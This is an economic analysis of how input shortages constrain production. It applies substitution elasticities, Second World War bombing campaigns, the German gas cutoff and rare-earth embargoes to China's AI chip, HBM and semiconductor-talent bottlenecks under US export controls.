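The US export controls of October 2022 restricted people as well as goods. From 12 October, "US persons" needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, even when the products involved were outside US export rules. According to K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022), the restriction covered shipping such items, helping others to ship them, and servicing them. It applied to US citizens, green card holders and anyone living in the United States.

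The rule's first effects were abrupt. American toolmakers withdrew their support staff from Chinese factories, according to WITA, the Washington International Trade Association. This threatened machines that Chinese companies already owned, which need constant maintenance. An assessment in Semiconductor Digest described a wave of departures and resignations. Evertiq cites an estimate that 43 Americans held chief-executive-level jobs at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, and says the rule forced these executives to choose between their nationality and their profession.

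The rule did not stop Chinese chipmaking, although one entrepreneur quoted in a SemiWiki article wrote that it was "paralyzed overnight". Less than a year later, Huawei was selling a phone with SMIC's 7 nm chip. The rule may still have done lasting damage through slower repairs and lower yields, but its effect is hard to isolate because Washington restricted chipmaking equipment in the same week.

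### Former ASML engineers in China

China has also recruited experts from abroad. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that former ASML engineers built the country's prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. Two people with knowledge of the project said reverse-engineering the technology would have been nearly impossible without them. Some work under false names, and the recruiters favoured recently retired engineers born in China, who face fewer professional constraints.

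In a recruitment drive that began in 2019, China offered semiconductor experts signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), plus help with buying a home. These offers are much stronger evidence that such experts are scarce than a company's complaint about a shortage, although a government pursuing self-sufficiency may pay more than their skills would earn commercially.

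The project is also training its own people. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography parts while a camera films each desk, and those who succeed get a bonus. The recordings could turn an individual's skill into knowledge that the organisation keeps.

Recruiting engineers from ASML does not provide all the necessary know-how, because Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's machines. An engineer who assembled the machines may know what the mirrors must do without knowing how to make them. ASML itself had a working prototype in 2001 and told Reuters that it took nearly two decades to get to the first commercially available chips, in 2019.

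### Is talent the deepest constraint?

The case for skilled labor as the binding constraint is that people design the chips, build the factories and keep the machines working, so every other input ultimately depends on skill. Much of this is right over a decade, because a government can pay for a building and, if export rules allow, the machines inside it, but experienced engineers take longer to produce. Santos and Hani note that better schooling takes one or two decades to change the workforce. AnnaLee Saxenian of the University of California, Berkeley, quoted on SemiWiki, says that virtually all the people who built Taiwan's chip industry had some tie to Silicon Valley. China's EUV project is an attempt to repeat that transfer of know-how under much worse conditions.

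An input is the binding constraint if more of it would raise output within the period in question. Chip production would stop without skilled workers, but it would also stop without electricity or pure water, so being essential does not make an input the binding constraint. TSMC and SK Hynix have excellent engineers but still cannot meet demand, largely because they lack finished factories. Hiring 1,000 more process engineers today would do little to raise either company's output next year.

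If a lack of know-how is the binding constraint anywhere, it is most likely in Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM probably limits how many of its most capable chips China can make, and CXMT would get over 40 percent more stacks from the same wafers if it raised its combined yield from 21 to 30 percent. A team from SK Hynix might achieve that within a year. But CXMT may also lose stacks because export controls keep it from buying the best bonding machines, and better staff could make up for only part of that loss.

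### AI tools

AI could help most with work that involves searching data, such as tracing a defect to the step that caused it. In the learning-curve example, suppose better software meant that each doubling of output removed 30 percent of defects instead of 20 percent. Yield would then take four months to reach 41 percent, instead of about nine. Leading manufacturers might benefit first, since such software needs data from a factory's own wafers and TSMC has far more wafers than SMIC. Design software could help Huawei get more computing power out of each die, but it would do less to improve SMIC's yield.

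Labour market evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not show that the constraint has loosened. In Business Phoenix's *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge* reports a 2026 forecast that the United States will still need about 104,000 more engineers and 73,000 more technicians by 2030. This is weak evidence that the constraint persists, because a forecast built on announced factories could easily miss a recent jump in productivity. The fall in employment since 2023 could reflect automation, but it could also reflect slow hiring and factories that have yet to open. A new production line that reached high yields unusually fast, with fewer engineers than earlier lines, would be much better evidence that the constraint had loosened. Even then, installing the machines, the job that delayed TSMC in Arizona, would take experienced people on site.

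## Substitution and how far it loosens a constraint

When TSMC could not find enough experienced installers in Arizona, it flew people in from Taiwan. Producers short of memory, wafers or power also look for ways to manage with less, and how well they succeed determines how much the shortage limits them. The four-input example excluded this possibility by assuming that every chip needs the same inputs in the same amounts.

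### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how much producers change their mix of two inputs when relative prices change. If HBM becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to logic dies and producers respond by using 0.5 percent less HBM per die, the elasticity is 0.5.

Economists often assume that the elasticity stays the same however far the mix shifts. This gives the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

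output = [s·x^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s)·z^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here x is the fraction of the scarce input that remains, z is the fraction of all other inputs that remains, s is the scarce input's share of spending before the shortage, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The formula used to test Hulten's rule is the case where z is 1. As σ approaches zero, output becomes min(x, z), the fixed-proportions function. When σ is 1, output is x^s × z^(1−s).

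The table shows how much output falls when producers lose part of one input and keep all the others. It compares a minor input, which accounts for 5 percent of spending, with a major one, which accounts for 60 percent. Memory is a major input for AI chips. It accounted for 63 percent of the big American designers' component spending in late 2025.

| Elasticity | Minor input, 10% cut | Minor input, 50% cut | Major input, 10% cut | Major input, 50% cut |
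|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 1.5% | 41% | 8% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 4.8% | 6.3% | 38% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 3.4% | 6.1% | 34% |

An elasticity of substitution of 0.05 prevents most of the damage from a 10 percent cut in the minor input but gives little protection against losing half of it. Even with an elasticity of 1, a 50 percent cut in the major input lowers output by a third.

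Elasticities tend to rise with time, which economists call the Le Chatelier principle. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) gives the example of a glassmaker that probably cannot switch a furnace from gas to fuel oil overnight but may manage it given enough time. The *Appendix to “What if?”* (2022), part of a study of Germany's dependence on Russian gas, cites a survey that puts the elasticity for natural gas at 0.18 within a year and 0.68 after that. At those values, losing half of an input that accounts for 5 percent of spending would reduce output by 15 percent at first and 4 percent later.

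A chip designer can use fewer HBM stacks in a later generation, but it cannot change a finished package this quarter. Stockpiles keep factories running until the new design is ready. China's stockpiled HBM lasted until Huawei could release the Ascend 950PR, which probably needs none.

### Two chip designs

A country's elasticity of substitution can be higher than that of any of its products, because the country can change which chips it makes even if it cannot change the proportions of inputs each chip requires. Moll and colleagues cite a 1955 result by the economist Hendrik Houthakker, who showed that firms with fixed input proportions can add up to an economy with an elasticity of 1.

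Suppose the country in the four-input example has enough packaging and power, and can make two chips. Chip A provides 1 unit of compute from two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. Chip B provides 0.7 units from two dies and four stacks. The country has 1 million dies and 3.2 million stacks:

maximise A + 0.7B
subject to:

- 2A + 2B ≤ 1,000,000 (logic dies)
- 8A + 4B ≤ 3,200,000 (HBM stacks)

If the country made only chip A, it would run out of HBM at 400,000 chips and have 200,000 logic dies left. The best mix is 300,000 of A and 200,000 of B, which uses all the HBM and dies and provides 440,000 units. Four more stacks would let the country make one more A in place of a B, a gain of 0.3 units. The shadow price of a stack is now 0.3 ÷ 4, or 0.075, compared with 0.125 when the country made only A. Logic dies are now a binding constraint too, with a shadow price of 0.2 units each.

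| HBM stacks | Best mix | Compute | Compute from A alone | Gain from one more stack, best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 million | 300,000 A, 200,000 B | 440,000 | 400,000 | 0.075 |
| 2.88 million | 220,000 A, 280,000 B | 416,000 | 360,000 | 0.075 |
| 2 million | 500,000 B | 350,000 | 250,000 | 0.075 |
| 1.6 million | 400,000 B | 280,000 | 200,000 | 0.175 |

A 10 percent cut in HBM, to 2.88 million stacks, reduces output by about 5.5 percent instead of 10 percent. The second design roughly halves the effect of a small embargo, but it also makes the country vulnerable to a loss of logic dies, which were previously in surplus.

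Packaging could limit the gain. If the country could package only 450,000 chips, as in the original example, it could produce at most 350,000 of A and 100,000 of B, or 420,000 units. Huawei faces a similar trade-off. Epoch AI notes that Huawei could pair less memory with each unit of compute, but this would need more logic per chip and could move the bottleneck to SMIC's wafer output.

### The German gas debate

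The best-known recent test of these ideas involved Germany's supply of Russian gas. Less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) estimated in *What if?* what Germany would lose if Russian energy stopped arriving. Russia had supplied about 55 percent of Germany's gas. They assumed that other suppliers could replace little of it and that power stations could save some gas by burning coal, which left Germany with 30 percent less gas.

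With gas at 1 percent of national spending and an elasticity of 0.1, the CES function gives a loss of 2.3 percent. The forecast was a fall in GDP of between 0.5 and 3 percent, with the upper figure rounded up from 2.3 to allow for effects outside the model. With an elasticity of zero, the same shortfall would have cut GDP by 30 percent.

German industry expected much worse. Martin Brudermüller, the chief executive of the chemical company BASF, asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Studies paid for by trade unions and business groups estimated the loss at 6 to 12 percent or more. Critics feared that a lack of gas would stop the production of glass, then bottles, then medicines. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on the mathematical models that predicted a smaller loss, and Germany kept buying Russian gas. Russia itself cut deliveries from June and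 closed its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August.

Moll and Schularick, who had both worked on the forecast, reviewed it with Zachmann in 2023. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany used about 20 percent less gas than in the same months of the three previous years, and its industry used 26 percent less. With an elasticity of zero, industrial production would also have fallen by about 26 percent. Instead it fell only slightly overall, although output in energy-intensive sectors fell by almost 20 percent. BASF cut ammonia production at its main German site and brought in ammonia from its plants abroad, including in the United States. The economy shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated.

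In *The “Baqaee-Farhi Approach” and a Russian Gas Embargo*, a working paper from a German trade-union foundation, Geerolf (2023) argues that the forecast's method is strongly biased towards small losses. In a comment published with the retrospective by Moll and colleagues, the economist James Hamilton largely accepts the forecast but objects that the simple CES calculation assumes all workers and machines stay employed, which rules out a recession.

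Hamilton also thinks the main reason for the mild outcome was that Germany did not have to adjust alone. It passed on much less gas to its neighbours, so its own supply fell far less than its imports. Moll and colleagues estimate that the loss of Russian gas equalled 41 percent of earlier consumption and that other suppliers replaced 33 points of it. The CES function shows how much this mattered:

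| Cut in gas | Loss at an elasticity of 0.1 | Loss at an elasticity of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, the actual fall in use | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 41%, with no replacement supplies | 8% | 25% |

Low elasticities were enough for Germany because it could buy most of the missing gas elsewhere, at a very high price. China cannot legally replace HBM this way. Memory's share of an AI chip's component cost is also about 60 times as large as gas's share of German spending was. Chinese compute is therefore more like Germany's chemical industry than the German economy as a whole, because an embargo on HBM could reduce it sharply while barely affecting China's GDP.

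### Substitutes for scarce chips

A country short of AI chips can still get more compute, but each method uses more of something else.

| Substitute | What it saves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller dies | Logic wafers | More packages and connections |
| More chips per cluster | Performance per chip | More chips, memory, power and networking |
| More electricity | Efficient chips | Power stations and cooling |
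| Older machines | EUV scanners | Machine time, yield and density |
| Rented foreign compute | Chips at home | Dependence on another government |

Switching to smaller dies let Huawei get more compute out of each wafer. But each Ascend 950 provides only about two thirds of the compute of a 910C, so Huawei has to package and connect about 50 percent more chips to get the same total.

To make up for weak chips, Huawei connects more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910 chips and 192 ordinary processors through a fast network that lets any chip use data held by any other. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, tested it on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, so part of it is divided into many small sub-networks, called experts, and it uses only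 a few of them for each token. The team put each expert on its own die, using 320 dies in all, and the network carried tokens between them.

Each Ascend chip processed 6,688 tokens of prompt per second and produced 1,943 tokens of answer per second. Both figures beat published results for Nvidia's H100 and H800, relative to each chip's rated speed. When the engineers required a token at least every 15 milliseconds instead of every 50, output fell to 538 tokens per second. The results show that a good network can keep weak chips busy, but most of the engineers worked for Huawei, and they compared a system they had tuned themselves with other teams' figures. Training is harder than running a finished model. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia chips.

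CloudMatrix does not relieve a shortage of chips or memory. Its 384 chips provide about 290 H100e, while the 72 B300s in an Nvidia rack provide 180. At the wattages assumed earlier, the CloudMatrix chips draw three times as much power as the B300s for 1.6 times the compute. They also need about 170 gigabytes of HBM per H100e, while the B300s need 115.

Larger clusters are also harder to connect. Huawei plans to ship a system of 8,192 chips at the end of 2026, but at that size it cannot give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. Data travelling between distant chips has to pass through shared links, which can become congested. Software therefore has to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips, and Huawei has not published measurements of how well this works.

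Electricity is the cheapest of these substitutes for China, but it only helps once there are chips to run. A 910C needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year of power costs about $1,400, less than a tenth of the chip's price of roughly $16,000.

SMIC already uses older lithography machines in place of EUV scanners. Epoch AI argues that using them to make more advanced chips would slow production and raise costs, and SMIC will probably remain at the 5 nm class until at least the end of the decade.

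Renting foreign compute is the closest equivalent to BASF's imported ammonia. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia uses Korean memory and Taiwanese wafers without importing either. It can use the newest chips without waiting for a factory. But it gains no compute at home, and Washington could restrict the rentals much faster than China could replace them.

### Better algorithms

The other substitutes change how a country produces compute. Better algorithms reduce how much it needs:

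useful AI output = compute in use × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of useful work a model or its software gets from each unit of compute. Doubling it has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, but requires no new factory.

Some algorithms save one input more than another. Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, another mixture-of-experts model, has 718 billion parameters but uses only 39 billion for each token. This saves a great deal of arithmetic, but all the parameters still have to be in memory, and at one byte each they would fill the memory of almost six 910Cs. Such a model therefore relieves a shortage of logic more than a shortage of memory. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 saves memory, and Zuo and colleagues report that their 8-bit version of R1 was about as accurate as DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks.

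Serving software can matter as much as the model. In tests by SemiAnalysis that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one software setup and 9,228 with another. A Chinese company with poor software could therefore gain more from improving that software than from a large new delivery of chips.

Rivals can use most of these ideas too, especially since Chinese AI companies tend to publish their models and methods. Suppose one country has 1 million H100e and its rival has 7 million. If both double their algorithmic efficiency, their chips can do what 2 million and 14 million H100e could do before, and the rival still has seven times as much capacity. The first country can serve its hospitals and businesses much better, but it hasn't narrowed the gap. Epoch AI makes the same point about memory: algorithms that need less bandwidth would help Huawei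 sell chips with slower memory, but they would also ease Nvidia's memory shortage.

Software tuned to particular hardware is harder for rivals to copy. Much of the work on CloudMatrix is tuned to Huawei's hardware, so Nvidia's customers could not use it directly. But Nvidia has had far longer to tune its own software, so Huawei's gains mostly narrow Nvidia's lead.

### Where substitution stops

In the two-design example, substitution stops at 2 million stacks, because the country is then making only chip B and has no design that uses less memory. Below that point, losing four stacks means making one fewer chip B instead of replacing an A with a B. The shadow price of a stack rises from 0.075 to 0.175, which is higher than when the country could make only chip A. Output also starts to fall in proportion to the HBM supply, and some logic dies go unused. With 1.6 million stacks, 200,000 dies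 would be left over.

If Huawei ran out of ways to save HBM, the price of HBM would rise sharply again, finished logic dies would go into storage, and customers would refuse more chips with slow memory. Customers have not refused them yet, and the price of those chips has risen this year. Generating long answers may reach the limit first, because it depends most on fast memory.

The scarce input's share of spending is another guide. Under fixed proportions, *Appendix to “What if?”* notes, the price of a scarce input would rise until it took all spending and the other inputs became worthless. Its economists dismissed this as absurd for a whole economy. They also derived a rule that turns the change in share into a loss:

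loss ≈ average of the share before and after × fall in the input, in logarithms

For example, if gas imports fell by 30 percent (0.36 in logarithms) and gas went from 1.2 to 4.8 percent of national spending, the loss would be the average share, 3 percent, times 0.36, or about 1 percent. Gas actually rose from about 1 percent of German spending to about 4 percent, which suggests Germany still had ways to save gas.

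The grey-market price of HBM in China is a better figure to use in the rule than contract prices, which understate how scarce HBM is. At about $4,000 a stack, the four stacks in an Ascend 950DT would cost $16,000, more than 40 percent of the roughly $37,000 that Huawei was asking for the chip in September, according to Reuters. If that share kept rising while the chip's memory stayed the same, Huawei would probably be running out of substitutes.

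## Past attempts to stop production by cutting off one input

A government that cuts off an input is counting on its target running out of substitutes. In the Second World War, the Allies tried to halt German arms production by bombing ball-bearing factories, and later destroyed most of Germany's fuel supply. More recently, Japan and China have restricted exports of chip materials and rare earths. The results have ranged from no measurable loss of output to the German army running out of petrol.

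### The chokepoint argument

The case for cutting off one input rests on four premises:

1. The target's producers need the input.
2. They cannot replace it, or learn to use less of it, before the shortage hurts them.
3. Whoever controls the input can and will withhold it.
4. The target has no other source, such as stocks, another supplier or smugglers.

If all four are true, output falls in proportion to supply, as in the fixed-proportions formula. Showing that producers need an input is usually easy, but it is little help in predicting what happens when they lose a third of it, because they may be using much of it for things they could do without.

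### German ball bearings, 1943

The US Army Air Forces believed that precise daylight raids on a few industries would hurt Germany more than bombing whole cities. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the Allied chiefs approved a joint bomber plan on 18 May 1943 that depended on choosing the right targets. American economists in the Enemy Objectives Unit in London advised on the choice, although CIA's *Beginnings of Air Targeting* describes them as one of many sources of advice.

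Ball bearings looked like an ideal bombing target because most machines with fast-turning parts need them, and plants around one town, Schweinfurt, made about half of Germany's output. The best account of what followed comes from the US Strategic Bombing Survey, a team of soldiers and civilians who examined German factories and records as the war ended. Air University Press' *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987) reprints its summary report.

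On 17 August 1943, 200 bombers attacked Schweinfurt, which made about half of Germany's bearings, and 36 were lost. Schweinfurt's output in September was 35 percent of its earlier level, so if the other German plants kept working normally, the country lost about a third of its bearing production (0.5 × 0.65). In a second big raid on 14 October, 62 of 228 bombers were lost and another 138 were damaged. American commanders could not accept such losses, so they stopped sending bombers that far without fighter escorts and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

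During the pause, a German official with unlimited priority for workers and materials spread production across many sites. The bombs had wrecked the buildings but done much less harm to the machine tools inside. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, and factories drew on substantial stocks. Bearing output had returned to its earlier level by the autumn of 1944. The Survey found no evidence that the raids had any measurable effect on essential war production. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, one of its directors, later called attacks of this kind "sadly useless" in Outlook India's *Corporate Power*.

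Allied planners were right that Germany needed bearings, but wrong to think it could not replace them in time. They also underestimated Germany's spare capacity. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey* reports Galbraith's finding that Germany had partly demobilised after defeating France in 1940 and did not use its full capacity for years afterwards. The raids might have done more damage to a fully stretched economy. Steadier raids might also have done more, since the whole campaign against bearings used only about half a percent of the bombs dropped in the air war.

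### Olson on target selection

The American economist Mancur Olson examined the Allied raids on German ball bearing plants in a 1962 article on target selection, which a column on VoxEU summarises. He blamed their failure on the idea that some goods are essential and others are not. He later wrote that it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury". Much German equipment had ball bearings where plain bearings would have worked. When supply fell, Germany used plain bearings there and saved the ball bearings for machines that needed them.

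Suppose a country uses 100 bearings a month, 40 of them in machines that cannot run without them. Losing a third of the supply leaves 67, enough for all of those machines. Losing 95 percent leaves five, and most of the machines stop. A model with fixed proportions would predict that the smaller loss cuts output by a third, but the actual fall could be close to zero. Olson criticised planners who used such models, including Leontief's input-output tables.

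Britain's food supply is another of Olson's examples. Before the war, Britain imported nearly two thirds of its calories. By 1942 German submarines and other wartime pressures had halved food imports, yet calories per person hardly changed, because Britain grew more food at home and was rich enough to have many inessential uses of food to give up. Olson expected blockades to fail mainly against wealthy economies that lose only part of their supply.

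His reasoning suggests that China could absorb a cut in advanced logic wafers more easily than an equal cut in HBM. SMIC also makes phone chips on its advanced lines, and the government could give up some of those to make AI dies. Almost all HBM already goes into AI chips, so China would have to give up its less valuable AI chips instead.

### Synthetic oil, 1944

The Allies' attacks on fuel were much more successful. Germany made nearly all its aviation petrol in 13 synthetic plants, mostly from coal. Bombers began striking the plants on 12 May 1944 and had hit every major one by July. Total output from the plants fell from 316,000 tons a month to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. Aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September.

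| | Ball bearings | Synthetic oil |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs dropped | 12,000 tons on the industry | 18,328 tons on the Leuna plant alone |
| Lowest output | 35% of normal at Schweinfurt | 5% of normal across the plants |
| Breaks between attacks | Four months after the October raid | Often a few weeks or less |
| Stocks | Substantial | Nearly gone within six months |
| Moving production elsewhere | Quick | Unfinished when the war ended |

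Germany repaired the oil plants about as energetically as it had the bearing factories, using as many as 350,000 workers. At Leuna, the largest plant, several thousand men restored some production within about ten days of the first raid. Bombers attacked again on 28 May, but the plant reached 75 percent of capacity by early July. It took 22 attacks to hold its average output to 9 percent of capacity until the end of the war.

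Synthetic oil plants were also much harder to disperse than bearing factories. Workers could move a bearing factory's separate machines to a barn or a mine, but an oil plant was one connected system of pipes and pressure vessels. Germany could not rely on another source for long, because Soviet troops took the Romanian oil fields in August 1944. By December, Germany's fuel reserves were too small to support the Ardennes offensive, and many tank units were lost when they ran out of petrol.

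The same plants also supplied nitrogen for explosives and fertiliser. Farms had been due to get 54 percent of it in 1943–44, and Germany protected ammunition production by cutting the farms' share, eventually to nothing. Once there was no more nitrogen to divert from farms, explosives output fell and factories began filling shells partly with rock salt. By Olson's reasoning, a severe shortage should unfold this way, with little military effect until the inessential uses run out.

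Harrison and Voth, who compared how Britain and Germany adapted to economic warfare, conclude that Germany cracked only after the Allies had spent far more time and effort than they expected. The oil campaign's success also depended on the defeat of the German air force that spring, which let bombers return to the same targets repeatedly.

### Rubber and the industry that replaced it

Japan's conquest of South-East Asia in early 1942 cut the United States off from about 90 percent of its natural rubber. Truck and aircraft tyres depended on it, and there was no ready substitute. The government had stockpiled enough for roughly a year of normal use. It rationed petrol nationwide, largely to save tyres, and paid for dozens of plants to make synthetic rubber from petroleum and alcohol. American output of synthetic rubber rose from under 10,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944, and the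 industry continued after the war.

Chemists had already worked out how to make synthetic rubber before the war, so the Americans needed to build plants rather than invent a process. A country cut off from a technology it does not yet understand would need much longer. China's attempt to build an EUV lithography machine is closer to that case.

Germany also had little natural rubber, with only enough in stock for two or three months at the start of the war. It relied on four synthetic rubber plants, which depended on the oil industry. The largest, at Schkopau, used hydrogen from Leuna and lost its production when bombs shut Leuna down. By the end of 1944, German synthetic rubber output was about a sixth of its wartime peak. The Survey found no sign that the shortage had limited the army before the war ended, but thought it would have become critical. A substitute can therefore remove one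 chokepoint and create another. For Chinese HBM, the new chokepoint might be imported chipmaking tools.

### Japan's controls on South Korea, 2019

In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, Japan began requiring individual licences for exports of three materials to South Korea. They were hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, used in displays. Japanese companies made most of the world's supply, and Samsung and SK Hynix needed the first two to make memory chips. Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell to zero in August.

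The Korean chipmakers kept their factories running by using stockpiles, approving hydrogen fluoride from domestic and other foreign suppliers faster than they normally would, and buying some photoresist from Belgium. Japan began granting licences within weeks and removed the special controls in March 2023.

Japan's export controls on South Korea are a weak test of whether a complete embargo would have worked, because Japan never imposed one. Stopping all photoresist exports would have hurt Japanese suppliers and Japanese buyers of Korean memory. The controls gave Korean companies a reason to qualify other suppliers, and some of the business they moved away from Japan never returned. A supplier may therefore have less power to withhold an input than its market share suggests, and may lose some of that share by trying.

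### Rare earths after 2010

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts in strong magnets, lighting and catalysts. In 2010, China was almost the only supplier of most of them, and it tightened its export limits during a territorial dispute with Japan. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that world prices rose by factors of 10 to 45 and stayed high for about five years. China relaxed the limits in 2015 after the United States won a complaint at the World Trade Organization.

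Manufacturers can absorb even such extreme price rises. If rare earths account for 0.1 percent of the cost of a car motor, a 45-fold price rise adds 4.4 percent to the motor's cost. Manufacturers could pay, but they also had a strong reason to use less. Toyota, Honda, Hitachi and others soon announced work on products with few or no rare earths.

The economists measured the response by calculating how much rare earth each industry needs and how hard it is to replace, then comparing more and less exposed industries before and after 2010. Outside China, patents for using rare earths more efficiently or replacing them rose sharply. Exports from an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average also grew 0.35 percentage points faster per year in 2010–2018 than in 2002–2009. The same did not happen in China, where rare earths remained plentiful.

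The gain is small, about 3 percent over eight years, and some of it came after China had relaxed its limits. In the economists' model, foreign countries suffer considerable losses if their technology stays fixed, and innovation later removes almost all of that loss. A target that can innovate may therefore still suffer badly in the first year or two.

High prices also brought in new suppliers, but not all of them lasted. The American company Molycorp restarted a mine in California, then went bankrupt in 2015 after prices collapsed. Australia's Lynas survived with financing backed by the Japanese government. A dominant supplier can drive competitors out of business by selling freely again, so the threat of another embargo can remain after the first one ends.

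### Rare earths in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 China began to require case-by-case licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which magnets need to work at high temperatures. In October it announced controls on five more, along with some processing equipment and products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, but suspended these measures for a year after trade talks with the United States. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), China extended the pause by only two months on 9 November 2026, while the April licences stayed in force. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes the extension as preserving part of a deal between Presidents Xi and Trump, so China gained bargaining power from controls it had mostly not enforced.

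Trade figures show that China has put pressure on particular countries rather than imposing a general embargo. Its exports of rare-earth magnets reached a record in the first half of 2026, according to *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026), but Beijing was holding back shipments to the United States and had restricted exports to Japan since January. MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) and China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026) give figures for August.

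| Chinese exports, August 2026 | Change in volume from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Magnets to the United States | −13% |
| Magnets to Japan | −17% |
| Rare-earth metals to Japan | −11% |
| Rare-earth compounds to Japan | −48% |
| Unwrought tungsten to Japan | −95% |

Monthly figures fluctuate, and Japan's magnet imports had fallen by 52 percent in July. Magnets can also reach the United States inside motors from other countries. China could try to stop this only by enforcing its suspended rules on foreign-made products.

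*China Rare Earth Export Value Jumps 61.1% in H1 2026* (2026) reports that China's exports of rare-earth ore and metals earned $308 million in the first half of the year, 61.1 percent more than a year earlier, even though their volume fell 6.4 percent. The average price therefore rose by about 72 percent (1.611 ÷ 0.936), far less than in 2010. A shift towards more valuable elements could explain some of the rise. By October the year's fall in volume had reached 8.7 percent, according to ПРАЙМ's *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%* (2026).

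Governments have reacted faster this time. In 2025 Lynas began producing separated dysprosium and terbium in Malaysia, and the US Defense Department guaranteed the American miner MP Materials a minimum price for ten years, which would protect the company if China flooded the market again. But new mines and refineries take years to reach full output, and China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths.

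### Two studies of American export controls

Famous episodes differ in too many ways for economists to use them to measure the average effect of a control. Economists can measure it when Washington restricts some companies or products and leaves similar ones alone.

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, studied American companies whose Chinese customers had been added to the Bureau of Industry and Security's trade lists. They identified 732 listed Chinese organisations, 92 of which had known suppliers in their data. They compared the American suppliers with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after.

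The suppliers cut back more than the law required. They ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on a list, probably because they feared those customers would resell the goods. They also started fewer new relationships in China. The study's text reports a drop of 60 to 68 percent, but its coefficients imply about 40 percent. The suppliers did not make up for this with new customers at home or in allied countries. Their revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their workforce by 6.6 percent, relative to the comparison companies. Their shares lost about 2.5 percent within 20 trading days of a listing, or $130 billion in total.

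The listed Chinese companies adjusted more successfully. They formed roughly 50 to 60 percent more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than unlisted companies did, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Suppliers in countries allied with the United States also gained, earning about 14 to 17 percent more revenue than comparable companies. ASML, for instance, sold more lithography machines to listed companies until the Dutch government restricted those sales years later.

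These results cover a wide range of industries, including telecoms and transport, and the supplier data end in 2023, so they provide little evidence about the product-wide chip controls that began in October 2022. The study also counts supplier relationships rather than the quantity or quality of parts, and a Chinese company that replaces an American supplier with a domestic one may get fewer or worse parts. CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?* argues in reply to one of the economists that the lost profits are real but letting foreign companies fill the gap is the larger danger. On that view, the finding about allied suppliers supports bringing allies into the controls.

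*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 American rule on goods with both civilian and military uses. The US government had proposed restricting exports to China in 77 product categories but dropped 18 before the rule took effect. The paper compares Chinese companies that had imported goods in the remaining 59 categories with companies that had imported goods only in the dropped ones.

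Imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent of their earlier average. Total imports of these goods fell by 55.4 percent, so other countries replaced only part of the loss. The affected companies raised their research spending by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Their Chinese suppliers applied for more than four times as many patents related to the controlled goods.

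The comparison is good but imperfect, since officials dropped products partly because the products had less military use or because China could buy them elsewhere. Patents are also a poor measure of whether a company can make a working replacement in volume. The study is therefore stronger evidence that controls push companies to innovate than that this innovation makes up for the lost imports.

### What separates the successes from the failures

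Stocks buy time, and a short formula shows how much:

months until stocks run out = stock ÷ (monthly use − monthly supply)

The table shows how long a country's three-month stock of an input would last, with and without a one-fifth cut in use.

| Share of supply lost | Use unchanged | Use cut by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 9 months | 22 months |
| Half | 6 months | 10 months |
| 95% | 3 months | 4 months |

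Cutting off an input reduces production only if replacing the lost supply takes longer than stocks last. A country that loses a third of its supply, roughly what happened to German bearings in the Second World War, can have almost two years for repairs. A country that loses 95 percent, as Germany did with synthetic oil, has hardly any time even if it economises. China's stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) lasted more than a year, but Chinese factories needed longer than that to replace it.

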